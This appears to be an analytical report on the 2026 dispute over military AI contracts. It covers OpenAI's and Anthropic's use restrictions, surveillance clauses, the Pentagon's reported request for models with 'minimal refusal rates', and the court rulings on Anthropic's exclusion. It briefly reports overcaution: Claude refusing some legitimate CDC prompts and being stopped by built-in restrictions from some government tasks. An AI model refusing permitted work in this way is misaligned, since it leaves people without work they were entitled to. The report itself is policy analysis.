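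This is the stronger of Anthropic's arguments, because a manufacturer is well placed to know what its product cannot do, and tests could show whether it is right. The law offers little protection here either. Warren noted in July 2026 that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main restraint is a Pentagon directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Pentagon can rewrite. Warren asked Hegseth whether he planned to change it.

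### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks hours after Hegseth acted against Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. OpenAI claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

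The contract language is weaker than that list. It lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes" and sets limits mostly by referring to existing rules. One clause bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract ties these limits to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so later changes could not loosen them. Tillipman replies that nobody can judge how well this works without seeing the full agreement.

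OpenAI also relies on technical controls. The models run only in the cloud, and the company operates the "safety stack", a set of safeguards that includes classifiers (programs that check for forbidden uses). OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the military. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself, which the agreement does not cover. But a model in the cloud could presumably still send instructions to a networked weapon.

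The surveillance clause drew the most criticism. It covered only "private information", so the Pentagon could still use personal data bought from brokers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, acknowledged that the wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance. Some users boycotted OpenAI, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

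On 2 March OpenAI announced new terms under which the Pentagon would not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon understood this limit to prohibit deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data. It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had been trying to calm the dispute but that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

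Tillipman focuses on who interprets these clauses. Anthropic wanted bans that applied regardless of what the law allowed. OpenAI's new surveillance clause opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which she reads as referring to legal authorities that the Pentagon interprets and applies. The word "intentionally" narrows the clause further. The contract language made public does not define domestic surveillance, so the Pentagon could argue that information about Americans was only a by-product of some other task.

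OpenAI could end the contract if it objected to something the Pentagon did, but only after the Pentagon had done it. Tillipman could not tell in March what kind of contract OpenAI had signed. The documents released in September indicate that it was an update to the 2025 prototype agreement. If so, the standard law on federal contract disputes does not apply, and OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated.

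The technical controls may protect more than the wording does, because they can stop a forbidden use before it happens. But if the safety stack blocks a lawful request, the published terms do not settle whether the Pentagon's right to any lawful use or OpenAI's control of its safeguards takes precedence. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped the quality of OpenAI's models would keep the government working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

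### An illustration: purchased location data

An example shows how the terms differ. Suppose the Pentagon has lawfully bought a dataset that tracks a million phones in an American city. An analyst asks a model to work out who owns each phone, list everyone who attended a political rally and identify the people they met afterwards.

Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would forbid this even though the purchase was legal. Claude might refuse the request because of its training. If it did not, Anthropic would probably never find out, because it would not see the request.

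Under OpenAI's original wording, the Pentagon could argue that data for sale on the open market is not "private information", and the request might well have been allowed. The March wording forbids it, because the analyst is deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data. That wording is broader than Anthropic's ban in one way, since it also covers surveillance that is not "mass". OpenAI's classifiers might also catch the request, if the company has set them up to look for it.

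Now suppose the analyst asks only for the contacts of a suspected foreign spy, and the model searches the whole dataset and returns the names of 300 Americans. Anthropic allowed foreign intelligence analysis, so Anthropic and the Pentagon could disagree about whether searching everyone's movements to find one person's contacts counts as mass surveillance. Under OpenAI's terms, the Pentagon could say it had not intentionally spied on Americans. It would make that judgment on the spot, while any formal dispute could take months or years.

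In her July letter, Warren asked whether the Pentagon buys location data and analyses it with AI, and whether its contracts allow incidental surveillance. She also asked whether all the companies on classified networks had accepted the same terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language it had not offered Anthropic.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

One of the released documents suggests that the Pentagon also wanted OpenAI's models to refuse fewer requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a contract version labelled P00003, under which OpenAI would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defines these as models built for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". It does not specify which requests they should stop refusing.

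OpenAI said it had never agreed to this. According to its spokesperson, Nate Evans, the document was an earlier Pentagon draft, and OpenAI had rejected the phrase before signing. The government's account changed several times:

- A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first told The Intercept that the document was the signed and executed contract.
- Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that answer.
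- Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, without giving a date.

A Pentagon spokesperson then said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether it appeared in an earlier one.

There is some evidence against OpenAI's account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper shows that OpenAI and the government agreed to a version of P00003 on 6 February. But that paper could refer to a version without the phrase, and releasing the wrong file is an easy mistake. The 27 February contract has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out the text beneath it.

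Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for models that rarely refuse. Khlaaf took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards". It could also be a more limited request, because commercial models sometimes refuse legitimate government work. In 2025, the ordinary version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to arrange access suited to the agency's work.

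## How the four suppliers fared in 2026

The four companies' positions almost reversed in the first nine months of 2026. All four held prototype agreements with the Pentagon at the start of the year, but Anthropic's Claude was the frontier model in use on classified networks. Defence and intelligence agencies had worked with Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025 through partners such as Palantir. Of Claude's three rivals, only Google's Gemini was on GenAI.mil.

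| Company | Classified networks | GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In use at the start of the year; about 90% of the work had moved to other models by 10 September | Never joined |
| OpenAI | Agreement on 27 February; in use in Maven by September | Since 31 August 2026 |
| Google | Agreement announced on 1 May | Since 9 December 2025 |
| xAI (part of SpaceX since February) | Agreement in February; users had tried it in Maven by September | Since 31 August 2026 |

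### Anthropic's exclusion

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower, barring Anthropic from supplying national security systems directly or as a subcontractor. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer told officials to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days.

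The Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of lawsuits. These presumably included the 2025 prototype agreement. Talks continued for a few days. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close", but no agreement followed. In late April Trump said that Anthropic was "shaping up", as Martin reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026). By early June the Pentagon had sent Anthropic its decision on whether to reconsider the designation, which stayed in place.

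Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which ruled differently. The first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for public criticism. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under that Act by 2 to 1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent, and noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it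 from doing some tasks for government users. It rejected the free speech claim because the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not on its views about regulating AI. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, quotes her as limiting the Act to "nefarious actors" who use deception. Clearinghouse's summary, which says she argued that Anthropic did fit the Act's definition, is therefore almost certainly mistaken. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings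 for the executive since 2018.

Even a complete court victory for Anthropic would not put Claude back on military networks. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, and her March preliminary injunction expressly allowed it to switch.

### The companies that replaced Claude

xAI and OpenAI had both agreed terms for classified work by the end of February. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with a wider group to put their technology on networks cleared for secret information. Martin names seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open-source models. The Pentagon's own list has eight. Martin was writing on the day of the announcement, so the Pentagon may have added a company after the first reports. SpaceX appears in place of xAI because it now owned the company.

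Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection held none of the four 2025 awards, which shows that a company did not need a 2025 prototype agreement to reach classified networks. Some of them mainly sell chips or cloud computing, so not all were direct replacements for Anthropic.

Replacing a model requires testing as well as a contract. According to Lin, when the Pentagon deployed Claude, Anthropic handed over a finished model, and cloud providers and the Pentagon tested its security. Evaluators then gave it prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with people's answers and baseline results. A deployed model does not change by itself, so each new version of Claude had to go through the same process and completely replace the old one.

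The military therefore had practice in swapping models, but moving to another company's model was probably harder because staff had built their work around Claude. For example, if an analyst had spent months refining instructions that got Claude to summarise intelligence reports in a particular format, the same instructions might make ChatGPT leave out something important, so somebody would have to test and rewrite them.

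On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent. The work in Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago". The Pentagon narrowly missed its own 180-day deadline, which ran out on 1 September.

Michael also said that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic". That may well be true, but the comparison would be unfair if the Pentagon stopped updating Claude when it began removing it in March.

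### Money

The awards were too small to change the competition by themselves. A ceiling of $200 million over two years averages $100 million a year, about 0.2 per cent of OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of November 2026. That revenue was about $50 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune cited in December. The Pentagon is known to have committed only $2.0 million to OpenAI. OpenAI was smaller when it signed, but the award was minor even then.

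Losing the Pentagon's business could cost a supplier much more than its award was worth. Anthropic told Lin's court that it might lose "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue if it could no longer do business with federal agencies and defence contractors. Anthropic made this estimate as a litigant and assumed that all the restrictions would take effect. Lin's injunction limited the immediate damage. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, describing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

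Anthropic did lose some business to a competitor, though. One partner, with an Anthropic contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency.

The awards could still lead to large sums through production contracts, but none has come to light.

### Access to classified work

Anthropic's early start gave it advantages that a competitor could not quickly acquire, and it had most of them before it won its prototype award in July 2025. The Pentagon had granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Claude had approval for sensitive unclassified data by June 2025, and defence contractors had built it into their own products.

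Anthropic's lead was less secure than it looked because many military users reached Claude through Palantir's software, and Palantir could switch to another model without changing the interface. This probably helps explain why the Maven work moved first. Anthropic had gained access quickly by working through Palantir, but Palantir kept the direct relationship with the users.

Anthropic's rivals gained those users and the chance to learn how their models perform in military work. Claude was once the main frontier model on classified networks, and no single rival has taken that position. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX now compete there with one another and, in some cases, with Microsoft, Amazon and Reflection.

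### Bargaining power

At his February meeting with Amodei, Hegseth said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" and that vendors would never hold a veto over it. He was partly right, since xAI and OpenAI both signed that month. Altman told OpenAI's employees that he expected xAI to accept any use. If he was right, OpenAI could not have preserved a limit on use by holding out alone, because the Pentagon would have taken the work to xAI.

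Other evidence suggests that the Pentagon was in a weaker position than Hegseth implied. It had other suppliers under contract, but apparently it could not yet do without Claude. With a replacement ready, Hegseth could simply have stopped buying Claude. Instead, he threatened to compel Anthropic to supply it, then required up to six more months of service. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. In his email of 4 March, after the designation, Michael wrote that he was "running out of time".

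Suppliers also kept some influence after they signed. OpenAI got new wording on surveillance three days after announcing its deal, although public criticism probably helped more than any threat to withdraw.

If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, it will give the Pentagon more leverage over every supplier. Under the majority's reading, what a company does to its product matters regardless of its motive. According to CCIA, Henderson warned that this would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. That arguably describes OpenAI, which has classifiers, better than Anthropic, which had no technical means of enforcing its bans.

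Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That is an exaggeration, because the Secretary must still find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But suppliers negotiating with the Pentagon now have to consider that they could lose more than the contract under discussion if they say no.

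### Reputation with staff and customers

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, although their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. The court lists one brief supporting the Pentagon and fifteen supporting Anthropic, including one from former service secretaries and retired senior officers. This is good evidence that the designation was unpopular among people who follow the subject closely, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic found it easier to hire or keep staff.

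Business customers were more nervous. More than a hundred contacted Anthropic to express what it called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". A firm that sells to the government could agree with Anthropic's two bans and still avoid Claude, because using it might put the firm's own contracts at risk. Trade associations told Lin that their members had lost contracts and might have to redesign products that used Claude. Most of these accounts come from Anthropic and its supporters, but the government did not dispute that defence contractors had begun reviewing their reliance on the company.

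OpenAI faced the opposite problem. It gained government work, but some users boycotted it and some of its employees protested. Its revenue by November makes lasting damage from the boycott unlikely, though that figure can't show what OpenAI would have earned without the boycott. xAI may have gained the most, since military approval could reassure customers put off by the Grok scandals.

### Whether the 2025 awards gave the Pentagon alternatives

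In September 2026, Michael said it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", whether or not it had fallen out with Anthropic. He told reporters that if the one model had been Gemini, or another that had failed to keep up, the military would have been stuck with something second-rate. He wanted several models because, he said, the leader changes every month and perhaps every week.

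Michael was right that the military depended heavily on Claude, as the months of migration show. But his description of the past, taken literally, is hard to reconcile with the facts. The Pentagon had signed with four frontier AI companies by July 2025, and its staff had used Gemini on GenAI.mil since December. He was presumably talking about classified work, but TechSpot had described Claude as just one of the few models available even for that.

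The Pentagon had contracts with all four suppliers but could not yet use all four models. Before a supplier can replace another on a classified network, it has to agree terms for that work and get its model through security checks, and then someone has to connect the model to the software that staff use. The 2025 awards left most of this undone. Grok, for instance, was still not active on classified networks eight months after xAI won its award.

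The 2025 awards made the switch somewhat easier. OpenAI's classified contract appears to be an update to its 2025 agreement, and officials had had months to get to know the companies. But the May agreements suggest that the Pentagon could have signed new suppliers fairly quickly without an earlier award. The 2025 agreements probably saved some time on contracting and much less on installing and testing the models.

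The awards cost about $8 million at signing and were a reasonable way to get to know four suppliers, but they gave the Pentagon little protection against losing one. The CDAO had never presented them as protection, so the more serious mistake was probably not getting a second model working widely on classified networks before the Pentagon threatened to drop the first.

The awards' stated purpose was to develop agentic workflows, and the evidence of progress is mixed. In July 2026 the CDAO's GenAI.mil team was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build AI agents. Yet in September an official told Vincent, "I can't build agents", and complained that GenAI.mil did not connect to other software, including email. The official paid for Claude at home and could do as much with it in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems, though this is one person's estimate. The complaint was more about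 the platform than the models on it, so adding suppliers would not solve the problem.

Michael's argument for using several models also counts against excluding Anthropic. If the best model changes from month to month, the Pentagon needs access to all the leading developers, including Anthropic. The government has already allowed for an exception in cybersecurity. On 1 May, according to Martin, Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk but called Mythos, its model with advanced cyber capabilities, "a separate national security moment". By then the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun deploying Mythos. Lin dates those reports to around mid-April, about seven weeks after Hegseth called his decision on Anthropic "final".
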